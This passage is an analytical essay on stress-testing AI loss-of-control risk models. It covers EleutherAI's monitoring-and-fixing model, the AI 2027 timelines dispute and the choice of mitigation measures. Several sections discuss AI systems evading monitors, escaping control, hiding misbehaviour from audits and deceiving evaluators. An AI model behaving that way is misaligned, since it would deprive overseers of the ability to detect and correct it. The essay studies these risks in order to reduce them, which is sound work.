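- To get the total index, she redraws only growth and keeps everything else. The index is 1 minus the correlation between the two outputs.

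In the example with independent inputs, the average risk is 13.4% when growth is fast and 2% when it is not. The variance of these averages is 23% of the total variance, so growth has a first-order index of 23%. Its total index is 77%, and oversight has the same two indices. The first-order indices add up to 46%, and the remaining 54% of the variance comes from the combination that the one-at-a-time test missed.

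The usual interpretation of these indices assumes that the inputs are independent. If fast growth and slow oversight always occur together, both have a first-order index of 100% and a total index of zero, because knowing one leaves nothing to learn from the other. A modeller who dropped every input with a total index of zero would drop both causes of the danger. The indices also don't show whether an input raises or lowers the risk, so an input that could only lower it can score as highly as one that could only raise it.

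### Searching for the inputs that produce failure

Another method, often called scenario discovery, starts from the bad outcomes:

- The modeller draws thousands of sets of inputs from wide ranges and runs the model on each.
- She marks every run that counts as a failure, such as a risk above 10%.
- She trims the ranges a thin slice at a time, each time choosing the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures.
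- She stops when further cuts would lose too many failures, then checks what share of all failures the remaining region contains and what share of its runs fail.

In the example, the region with fast growth contains every failure, but only 30% of its runs fail. Also requiring slow oversight narrows the region to 9% of the draws, all of which fail. This region accounts for 3.6 of the 5.4 percentage points of expected risk. People can agree on where it lies even if they disagree about how likely it is.

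The search can find a region only if the sample includes draws from it. EleutherAI used 260 draws for its charts of plausible futures and 900 for its analysis of warning signs. A dangerous combination that occurs on average once in 200 draws has a 27% chance of being absent from the 260 and about a 1% chance of being absent from the 900.

### Seven inputs that vary and five that do not

EleutherAI draws seven inputs for each simulated world:

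- leakage from AI labour;
- leakage from human labour;
- self-propagation;
- observability today;
- observability in the long run;
- the advantage of evasion over monitoring;
- the skill of AI at monitoring compared with that of humans.

The model draws today's observability and its long-run level independently, then discards any world in which observability would now be changing by more than ten percentage points a year. This filter weakly links the two values. Doubling the limit to twenty points hardly changed the results.

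Five other inputs keep their central values in every run: the fix rate, the share of intercepted work that filters destroy, the speed at which new systems replace old ones, the starting uncooperative share, and the starting ratio of human to AI labour. A variance-based analysis of these runs would give all five a sensitivity index of zero, however important they are. EleutherAI varied some of them in separate sweeps and found that the fix rate had a large effect and the share of work destroyed had little, but those sweeps kept the other inputs at their central values.

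The fix rate does interact with an input that EleutherAI samples. The central estimate of 1.27 comes from system cards whose values range from about 1.1 to 2.0. The table combines the two ends of this range with three values of self-propagation in EleutherAI's equations, holding all other inputs at their central values.

| Self-propagation | Long-run uncooperative share if the fix rate is 1.1 | If the fix rate is 2.0 |
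|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 17% | About 13% |
| 1.0 | About 30% | About 18% |
| 1.05 | Nearly all | About 23% |

With self-propagation at 0.9, the fix rate changes the result by about four percentage points. At 1.05, the fix rate determines whether uncooperative labour remains a minority or takes over. All six results are above EleutherAI's 10% threshold, so a modeller who only counted the runs that crossed it would see no effect. The findings of a sensitivity analysis therefore depend on which output the modeller measures.

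The sampling ranges also affect the headline result that 35% of worlds end well. In 18% of the draws, EleutherAI samples leakage from AI labour between 22% and 95%, far above its central estimate of 6.2%, to represent worlds where alignment is very hard. Under its equations, no world with leakage that high can stay below the 10% threshold. Without those draws, roughly 43% of worlds would end well. Including them is reasonable, but the 18% is a judgement about how likely such worlds are, and the simulation cannot test it.

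### The curve in AI 2027's forecast

To test a model's structure, the modeller writes a second set of equations that fits the same evidence, runs both versions with the same inputs and reports both results. A dispute about *AI 2027* shows how much the results can depend on the choice of equations.

The scenario came with a model of when a company would develop a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version starts in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives 45% weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

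In June 2025, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal showed in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the time horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on), so all of them together take 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. This is true whatever the starting horizon and however long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

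The table compares this curve with an exponential one. The two main forecasters' central estimates of the horizon a superhuman coder needs were 1.5 months and 10 years. The calculation assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out any speed-up from AI helping with research.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
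|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

The starting horizon hardly matters on the faster curve because of the curve's mathematical form, so a modeller who varies it and finds little effect has not learned anything about AI. Other inputs matter a great deal. Across the forecasters' 80% interval for the initial doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, the time until the horizon becomes infinite ranges from 25 to 90 months. Halving the reduction from 10% to 5% would also make it 90 months. The original model kept the reduction fixed at 10% in every run that used this curve, so its published range of dates understated the uncertainty. A later version let the reduction vary.

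AI Futures Project's December 2025 reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, argues that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, then AI with a horizon of 7.5 minutes should have a doubling time of 5 months, not 4.5, and the infinite horizon would arrive five months later. This answers the test with nanoseconds well and is a good reason to vary linked inputs together, but it does not show that the curve is right.

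Past data cannot settle which curve a forecast should use. titotal fitted two curves to the same measurements, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves and endorsed none of them, but someone could defend each by explaining away some of the data. Five put superhuman coders between less than a year and about ten years away, and the sixth never reaches them.

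AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit, and bases its case for a faster-than-exponential curve mainly on two theoretical arguments. First, an AI system that outperforms humans on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which only a faster-than-exponential curve can reach. Second, long tasks repeatedly use the same skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so progress on them should be faster. The group now thinks it should have given this curve more than 45% weight.

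These arguments support an upward bend at some point but give little indication of when it starts. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last between horizons of hours and weeks, and about 70% as long between weeks and years. He concluded that the model's constant 90% was too aggressive for short horizons compared with long ones. He kept the same type of curve because he found no better one that was equally simple.

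The critique also exposed ordinary errors. Fixing one bug delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. After the group made all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A risk model based on the original forecast would have assumed too little time to prepare, and so would probably have overstated the risk.

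### What moved the AI Futures Model

A replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), appeared the same month. It simulates how AI takes over coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With Lifland's median inputs, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031. With its own median inputs, the older model predicted January 2027 on the faster-than-exponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. Changing the curve in the old model therefore moved the predicted date by 20 months, and replacing the model moved it by another three years or more.

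AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference between the old and new models, using the faster curve for both.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI research help before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Computing power for experiments added to the model | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | 1 year |

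About three of the five years come from changes to what the model contains and how its parts interact. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The forecasters had not realised they were making this assumption. They say improving the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

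Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, tested the curve in the new model with his own inputs. Switching to an exponential curve delayed the predicted full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But with the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the exponential curve put it in 2030. The importance of the curve therefore depends heavily on the doubling time, which a test of the curve alone would not reveal. He also doubted that the required time horizon should stay the same when the curve changed.

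The new model has a similar interaction between when automation arrives and how strongly progress accelerates afterward. In the median case, if better research taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they accelerate at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 forecast. That last share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

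Part of this link arises because the modellers built in a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. If the link is real, the scenarios with the least time to prepare are also the most likely to have an explosive takeoff, and a risk model that sampled preparation time and takeoff speed independently would understate how often the two dangers coincide. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is real. He suspects that a later start could make takeoff extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated far more computing power by then.

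AI Futures Project corrected the published comparison in January 2026. The correction moved the new model's predicted date for a superhuman coder slightly later and made its predicted takeoff slightly slower.

### Variables that no sweep can reach

Sensitivity analysis can only vary what is in a model's equations. Running the AI 2027 forecast a million times would not have shown that diminishing returns would delay it, because no input represented them. The problem is easier to overlook with takeoff speed in EleutherAI's control model, because takeoff speed appears in the derivation and then cancels out. Its total Sobol index is exactly zero, as it would be for an input that has no effect in reality. A low index is evidence that an input is unimportant only if the equations allow it to affect the result.

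Lifland adjusts his model's forecasts by hand to account for missing variables. He moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because the model may contain unknown errors and training data may run short. But he raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of that milestone from 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He therefore expects the omissions to delay the start of an explosion but speed up what follows. The adjustments are guesses, but he publishes the figures from before and after, so readers can see how much the adjustments change the forecast.

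### Checks that catch more

The ranges tested should be wide enough to include values that would change the conclusion. In a second version of the AI 2027 model, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and reported that moving the curve's ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. As titotal pointed out, they were forecasting when AI would reach a score of 1.5, and every ceiling they tried was above that score. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach it. AI Futures Project has since clarified that its statement covered only the range it tested.

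Modellers can sample linked inputs jointly by giving them a shared cause. In a control model, for instance, a variable for competitive pressure could raise the growth rate and shorten safety tests in the same run. If the strength of the link is unknown, modellers can report results for both extremes, as with safeguards.

An analysis should report the results of rival model structures separately before combining them. If one set of equations gives a risk of 3% and another gives 30%, weighting them equally gives 16.5%. That average matches neither result and hides the most useful finding, that the choice of equations changes the risk tenfold. An obvious rival to EleutherAI's model is the version in which fixing faults takes human time.

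Backtests can find errors that a sweep of the inputs would repeat in every run. When titotal ran the AI 2027 model backwards, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had put AI's contribution to algorithmic progress at only 3–30%. The cause was the bug that shifted the forecast by nine months. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code made AI research about 3.1 times as fast, while the formula Lifland had intended gives about 1.9 times.

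A good backtest is weak evidence for a forecast. After the correction, the faster-than-exponential curve matched past time horizons much better, and the exponential curve matched the earliest ones worse. AI Futures Project attributes the good match largely to luck, because nobody had checked it before publication. There were also only 11 data points when titotal wrote the critique.

Nobody can backtest a loss of control, but people can check other predictions from models of control. EleutherAI predicts that, without more safety effort, the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upwards as AI labour replaces human labour, and that investigators will then find misbehaviour passing from one AI model to another. If AI takes over most of the work and neither happens, either the risk model's value for self-propagation is too high or monitoring has become much worse.

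## Choosing mitigation measures by the model

A government or company that trusts a risk model can use it to choose safety measures. It lists the options, such as more monitoring, faster fixes, a limit on the speed of progress or a pause, and estimates what each would cost. It then runs the model with every affordable combination and picks the one with the lowest risk. Alternatively, it can set an acceptable level of risk and look for the cheapest way to reach it. EleutherAI says its model is meant partly for this kind of comparison, arguing that even a simple model can show which measures affect the outcome.

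A model has to be more reliable for choosing measures this way than for forecasting. A forecaster needs it to be roughly right about the world as it is, but someone who searches hundreds of combinations for the lowest risk will tend to pick one whose risk the model underestimates.

EleutherAI's advice is specific enough to test. With many caveats, it suggests roughly tripling investment in safety, because in its model about three times as much monitoring would lower the long-run uncooperative share from 25% to just under 10%. It also suggests making the AI industry better able to change course when signs of danger appear, and considers this second suggestion more robust because it depends less on particular parameter values.

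### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the risk of losing control is 30%, and each of ten measures would lower it to 20%. A model estimates each effect without bias, but with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 points. The measure with the best score will therefore appear, on average, to lower the risk to 12.3%, when it would actually lower it to 20%.

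The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The average exaggeration grows with the number of measures compared, from 2.8 points with two to 5.8 with five and 12.5 with a hundred.

Errors that affect every measure equally do not contribute to the curse, because they don't change the ranking. If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.75, the exaggeration falls from 7.7 points to 3.8. Estimates from a single model probably share much of their error, so the curse may be fairly mild among them. But comparing the measures will not reveal the shared error, for example if the equations overstate every measure's benefit by five points.

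The usual correction moves each estimate towards the effect that the modeller would have expected before running the model:

corrected effect = expected effect + w × (estimate − expected effect)

w = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

Suppose similar measures lower the risk by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. In the model, a familiar kind of monitoring lowers it by 12 points, with an error of 2, and a new technique lowers it by 15 points, with an error of 8. The weight w is 0.8 for the monitoring and 0.2 for the new technique, so the corrected effects are 11.6 and 11 points, which puts the monitoring slightly ahead. Without the correction, the search favours measures whose effects people understand least.

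This problem does not much weaken EleutherAI's preference for monitoring over fixing, because EleutherAI compared only a few changes and developers can fix only the misbehaviour they observe. But the model doesn't include prices. If a company spends 10 units on monitoring and 3 on fixing, tripling the monitoring costs another 20, while increasing the fixing sixfold costs another 15. Fixing would then be the cheaper way to reach 10%.

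Tripling the monitoring may also take much more than three times the money. In its analysis of *AI 2027*, EleutherAI calls it plausible that the results of safety research grow with the square root of the investment. On that assumption, tripling the monitoring would take nine times the money.

### Buying just enough

A search for the cheapest way to reach a threshold stops as soon as it reaches it. If the estimated share is exactly 10% and the errors are symmetric, the true share is as likely to be above 10% as below it. In EleutherAI's equations, tripling monitoring gives a share of about 9.8%, just under the 10% threshold. The table shows how changing one other input affects that result.

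| Input | Favourable value | Long-run share | Unfavourable value | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A third lower | About 6% | A third higher | About 14% |
| Self-propagation | 0.9 | About 8% | 1.1 | About 12% |
| Fix rate | 2.0 | About 7% | 1.1 | About 11% |

None of the unfavourable values is extreme. EleutherAI's calibration gives leakage of 6.2% to 8.3%, depending on the recent trend in misbehaviour, and its central estimate is at the bottom of that range. At 8.3%, a company would need about six times today's monitoring to stay below 10%, rather than three times. If leakage is above about 12%, no amount of monitoring is enough at the central fix rate, because developers do not fix the observed faults quickly enough. Leakage exceeds 12% in almost a third of EleutherAI's random draws.

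To leave a safety margin, a company should aim below the threshold. If the error in the estimated share has a standard deviation of four points, the company should aim for 3.4% to have a 95% chance of staying under 10%, or 6.6% to have an 80% chance. In EleutherAI's equations, tripling both the monitoring and the fix rate gives about 5%, and the share stays below 7% even if leakage is a third higher. The case for more safety work is therefore much stronger than the case for tripling it specifically, though the case for more work also weakens if only a small part of misbehaviour passes itself on to successors.

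The 10% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so missing it by one percentage point would not necessarily matter much. A margin is more valuable if there is a real tipping point near the threshold, and nobody knows whether there is.

### Improving the indicator

Suppose a regulator requires each company's reported rate of misbehaviour to be below 2.1% of tasks. On EleutherAI's central estimates, the true rate today is 5% and monitoring catches half of it, so companies observe 2.5%. One company fixes enough faults to lower its true rate to 4%, and its reported rate falls to 2%. Another trains its systems in a way that makes misbehaviour harder to notice. Its true rate is still 5%, but monitoring now catches only 40% of the misbehaviour, so the company also reports 2%. If hiding misbehaviour costs less than fixing it, a search for the cheapest way to comply will favour hiding it.

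The second company need not intend to deceive anyone. If it tries many training methods and keeps those with the lowest reported rates, it will select some that reduce misbehaviour and some that conceal it. A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

Better monitoring, by contrast, raises the reported rate of misbehaviour. If a company triples the ratio of what its monitoring covers to what it misses, coverage rises from 50% to 75%, and reported misbehaviour rises from 2.5% to 3.75%, even though its systems are no worse. So a company that followed EleutherAI's advice would look worse at first than one that ignored it. Regulators who want more monitoring therefore have to assess the monitoring itself, for example by planting known faults and counting how many the company finds.

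They can also test old systems with new audits that the developer could not have trained against. EleutherAI argues that deception would first distort the reported rate of misbehaviour, and that a deceptive system would find it much harder to change the underlying rates of leakage and self-propagation. This is plausible for audits that several groups run independently, but less convincing if the audited AI systems helped to design the tests.

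A limit on the speed of progress also needs an indicator of that speed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk saying that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they did, a regulator who tested only public products would see slower progress while internal systems improved as fast as before.

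### How other people respond

EleutherAI's model holds policy fixed, so using it to search for mitigation measures assumes that each measure changes one parameter and nobody reacts. This assumption can be badly wrong. In a hypothetical race between two companies, the leader has an 80% chance of being first to build a system that could escape human control. The risk is 10% if the leader wins and 30% if its less careful rival does, so the total risk is 14%.

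The leader now considers a pause for safety work that would halve its own risk to 5%. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 10%. But if the rival keeps working and its chance of getting there first rises to 50%, the total is 17.5%, which is worse than with no pause. If the rival also pauses and halves its own risk, the total is 7%.

Military and security analysts have methods for this problem. The National Academies describe game-theoretic models in which each side responds to the other's moves. Adversarial risk analysis adds probabilities for an opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and reasoning. It works best with few opponents, so it could suit a race between a few AI companies. Applying it to the AI systems would be harder, because nobody has good data on what an uncooperative system would try to do.

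Responses in 2026 were mixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic, the company he leads, to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei also supports pacing only if it does not let China overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

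Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that this can happen but argues that Anthropic's effort to stay at the frontier also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence. A model that includes only one of these effects will give a wrong estimate of how a policy changes the risk when only one company adopts it.

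Companies may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. If better monitoring halves the share of dangerous acts that go unnoticed, but the company then gives its AI systems twice as much sensitive work, as many dangerous acts go unnoticed as before. EleutherAI's recommendation is sound only if developers do not respond to the extra safety by automating faster.

### Measures that score zero

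Takeoff speed cancels out of EleutherAI's equations, so anyone who used the model to allocate a budget would spend nothing on a speed limit, however cheap it was. This result changes if fixing faults takes human time. The next table adds tripled monitoring to the earlier calculation, in which developers always take four months to halve the known faults.

| AI labour doubles every | Long-run share with today's monitoring | With tripled monitoring |
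|---|---|---|
| 10 months | About 15% | About 6% |
| 5 months | About 25% | Just under 10% |
| 2.5 months | Nearly all | About 18% |

Halving the speed of growth now helps a good deal, especially when growth is fast. Tripling monitoring keeps the risk from rising to nearly 100% at the fastest speed, but does not lower it to the 10% target.

The model also cannot score several other measures. Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research in isolated environments, such as networks with no outside connection, so that a system that tries to escape cannot reach the outside world. EleutherAI mentions using older, better-understood AI systems for AI development instead of the newest ones. It also says its model cannot easily represent a breakthrough in alignment. Leaving these measures out makes the available choices look worse than they are, and may lead people to put too many resources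 into the measures that remain.

The model also leaves out the effects of false alarms, because it assumes that correction never falls on cooperative work by mistake. Suppose 5 of every 100 tasks involve misbehaviour, and monitors catch half of them but also flag 2% of the good tasks. About 43% of the flags are then false alarms. If tripled monitoring catches 75% of the misbehaviour but flags 6% of the good tasks, that share rises to about 60%. Investigating the false alarms could slow the work enough to make some other measure a better choice.

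### The September 2026 proposals

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed measures that people could test in this way, and so did Amodei. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that Chan and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity, so their proposals do not commit their employers. Most are options for policymakers to consider, without worked-out numbers.

| Measure | Effect in EleutherAI's model | What it depends on |
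|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability growth | None | Some safety work takes human time, regulators can measure internal capabilities, and rivals face the same limit |
| Embedded auditors | More observability | Auditors recognise misbehaviour, and someone acts on their reports |
| Pause | None on the long-run share | The warning comes in time, and developers use the pause to make lasting improvements |

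A speed limit would restrict how much capabilities could increase in a given period. Ord lists monthly limits as one possible restriction, along with compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability and bans on some approaches. With a limit of 15% a month, capability would double about every five months, so during the six-month response in the earlier example it would grow 2.3-fold instead of 64-fold.

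Chan and colleagues compare embedded auditors with the officials who supervise nuclear plants and banks. Amodei wants the auditors to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess training methods as well as finished systems. Auditors could shorten a response but not make it instant. If they cut the time needed to notice and recognise a danger from three months to one, a six-month response would take four months. If capability doubled every month, it would grow 16-fold during the response instead of 64-fold.

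On these numbers, a speed limit reduces the risk more than auditors do. But the comparison is slightly misleading, because a speed limit might be impossible to enforce without auditors. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. A search that scores each measure separately would leave out this dependence and could underestimate the value of auditors.

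The benefit of a pause also depends on what developers do during it. If they stop expanding AI labour for two months but keep fixing faults at today's rate, the known faults fall by about 29%. But in EleutherAI's model, the starting share does not affect where the share eventually settles. Once growth resumes, the benefit fades unless developers have permanently improved monitoring, fixing or training.

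Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because AI models could not yet act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers had nothing suitable to study. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. According to the Indian Express, his suggested uses for the time include better operations, research into what happens inside AI models, and more testing. He does not estimate how much each would help. thezvi doubts that careful operations and moderate caution are enough. If thezvi is right, a short pause would improve safety much less than Amodei expects.

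Chan and colleagues also propose preparing the means to pause particular research projects, in cooperation with data-centre operators. This fits EleutherAI's advice about changing course quickly. People can prepare this option without using it, so it can be useful even if they disagree about the current risk. It still relies on warning signs, which can be ambiguous or late.

### Choosing when the model may be wrong

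Decision analysts have developed several ways to choose without relying on a single estimate. The next table compares four policies in three possible worlds, using invented costs. Each number is the policy's cost plus the expected harm that remains. A policy's regret is its total cost minus the total cost of the best policy for the same world.

| Policy | Control is easy | Control is moderately hard | Control is very hard | Largest regret |
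|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 2 | 30 | 80 | 42 |
| Triple monitoring | 5 | 14 | 64 | 26 |
| Triple monitoring and limit speed | 16 | 20 | 40 | 14 |
| Long halt | 35 | 35 | 38 | 33 |

Three decision rules select different policies from the same table. If the three worlds have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, tripled monitoring has the lowest average cost, at 14.5. The long halt has the lowest worst-case cost, at 38. Monitoring with a speed limit has the smallest maximum regret, so the minimax regret rule selects it.

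In robust decision making, the analyst first finds where each policy fails, which scenario discovery can show, and then looks for a policy that does acceptably well in most plausible worlds. Here, tripled monitoring fails when control is very hard. If the other two worlds keep the same relative probabilities, adding the speed limit has the lower average cost once the very hard world is more than about 27% likely. People who disagree about whether that probability is 5% or 15% can still agree on the policy, because both values are below 27%.

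A company can also gather information before choosing a policy. If it learned for certain which world it was in, it could choose the best policy for that world, and the average loss would fall from 14.5 to 10.4. The information is therefore worth up to 4.1 units, minus any harm that occurs during the wait. Instead of waiting, the company may do better to triple its monitoring now and add a speed limit later if it learns that control is very hard. If the later limit worked as well as an early one, the average loss would be 12.1.

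EleutherAI's proposal to audit old AI systems with new tools is a good candidate for this kind of spending. If successive audits of the same system find more misbehaviour each time until the figure levels off, the final figure should be close to the true rate. Comparing it with the original audit shows how much that audit missed. This would improve the estimates of leakage and observability and, less directly, self-propagation. Companies would need to keep the old models, their testing tools and a record of how they were used, which is hard when an AI system has searched a web that has since changed.

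These audits give answers only after a delay, so they protect poorly against a sudden change. More information may not make the choice easier. The National Academies point out that an analyst who discovers a new way for a system to fail may become more uncertain than before. The possible failure is still worth knowing about before spending the rest of the budget.

### The costs of caution

A search that minimises the risk of losing control will lead to too much caution if it leaves out the losses that caution causes. Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits years earlier. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. In the table, the loss from delaying such benefits is part of the 35 units of loss from a long halt when control is easy. If the true figure is 60, a long halt is no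 longer the best policy in the very hard world either.

Strong measures can also concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. EleutherAI notes that the option to stop AI development completely would give a regulator a huge amount of power. A model that counts only loss of control leaves out these dangers, so using it to choose measures may reduce one risk by increasing another. EleutherAI sees better warning systems as a partial alternative, because people can share information widely without giving anyone authority over the whole industry.

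None of this shows that faster development is safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues against treating the risk as a fixed probability, since developers and governments can change it. But a useful comparison of measures has to include both the harm each one prevents and the harm it causes.

Rules based on the worst case also ignore how likely each world is, so adding a very unlikely world can change their recommendation. Suppose we add a fourth world to the table, in which catastrophe is certain without a long halt and the total costs of the four policies are 100, 104, 115 and 45. Minimax regret now recommends the long halt instead of monitoring with a speed limit, even if the new world has only a one-in-a-million chance of being real. A world that unlikely changes the average costs by only about a ten-thousandth of a unit. Adding an equally unlikely world in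 which a halt gives a reckless rival the lead could reverse the recommendation again. People therefore need to agree on which worlds are plausible enough to include before they use such a rule, because the rule provides no way to decide this.
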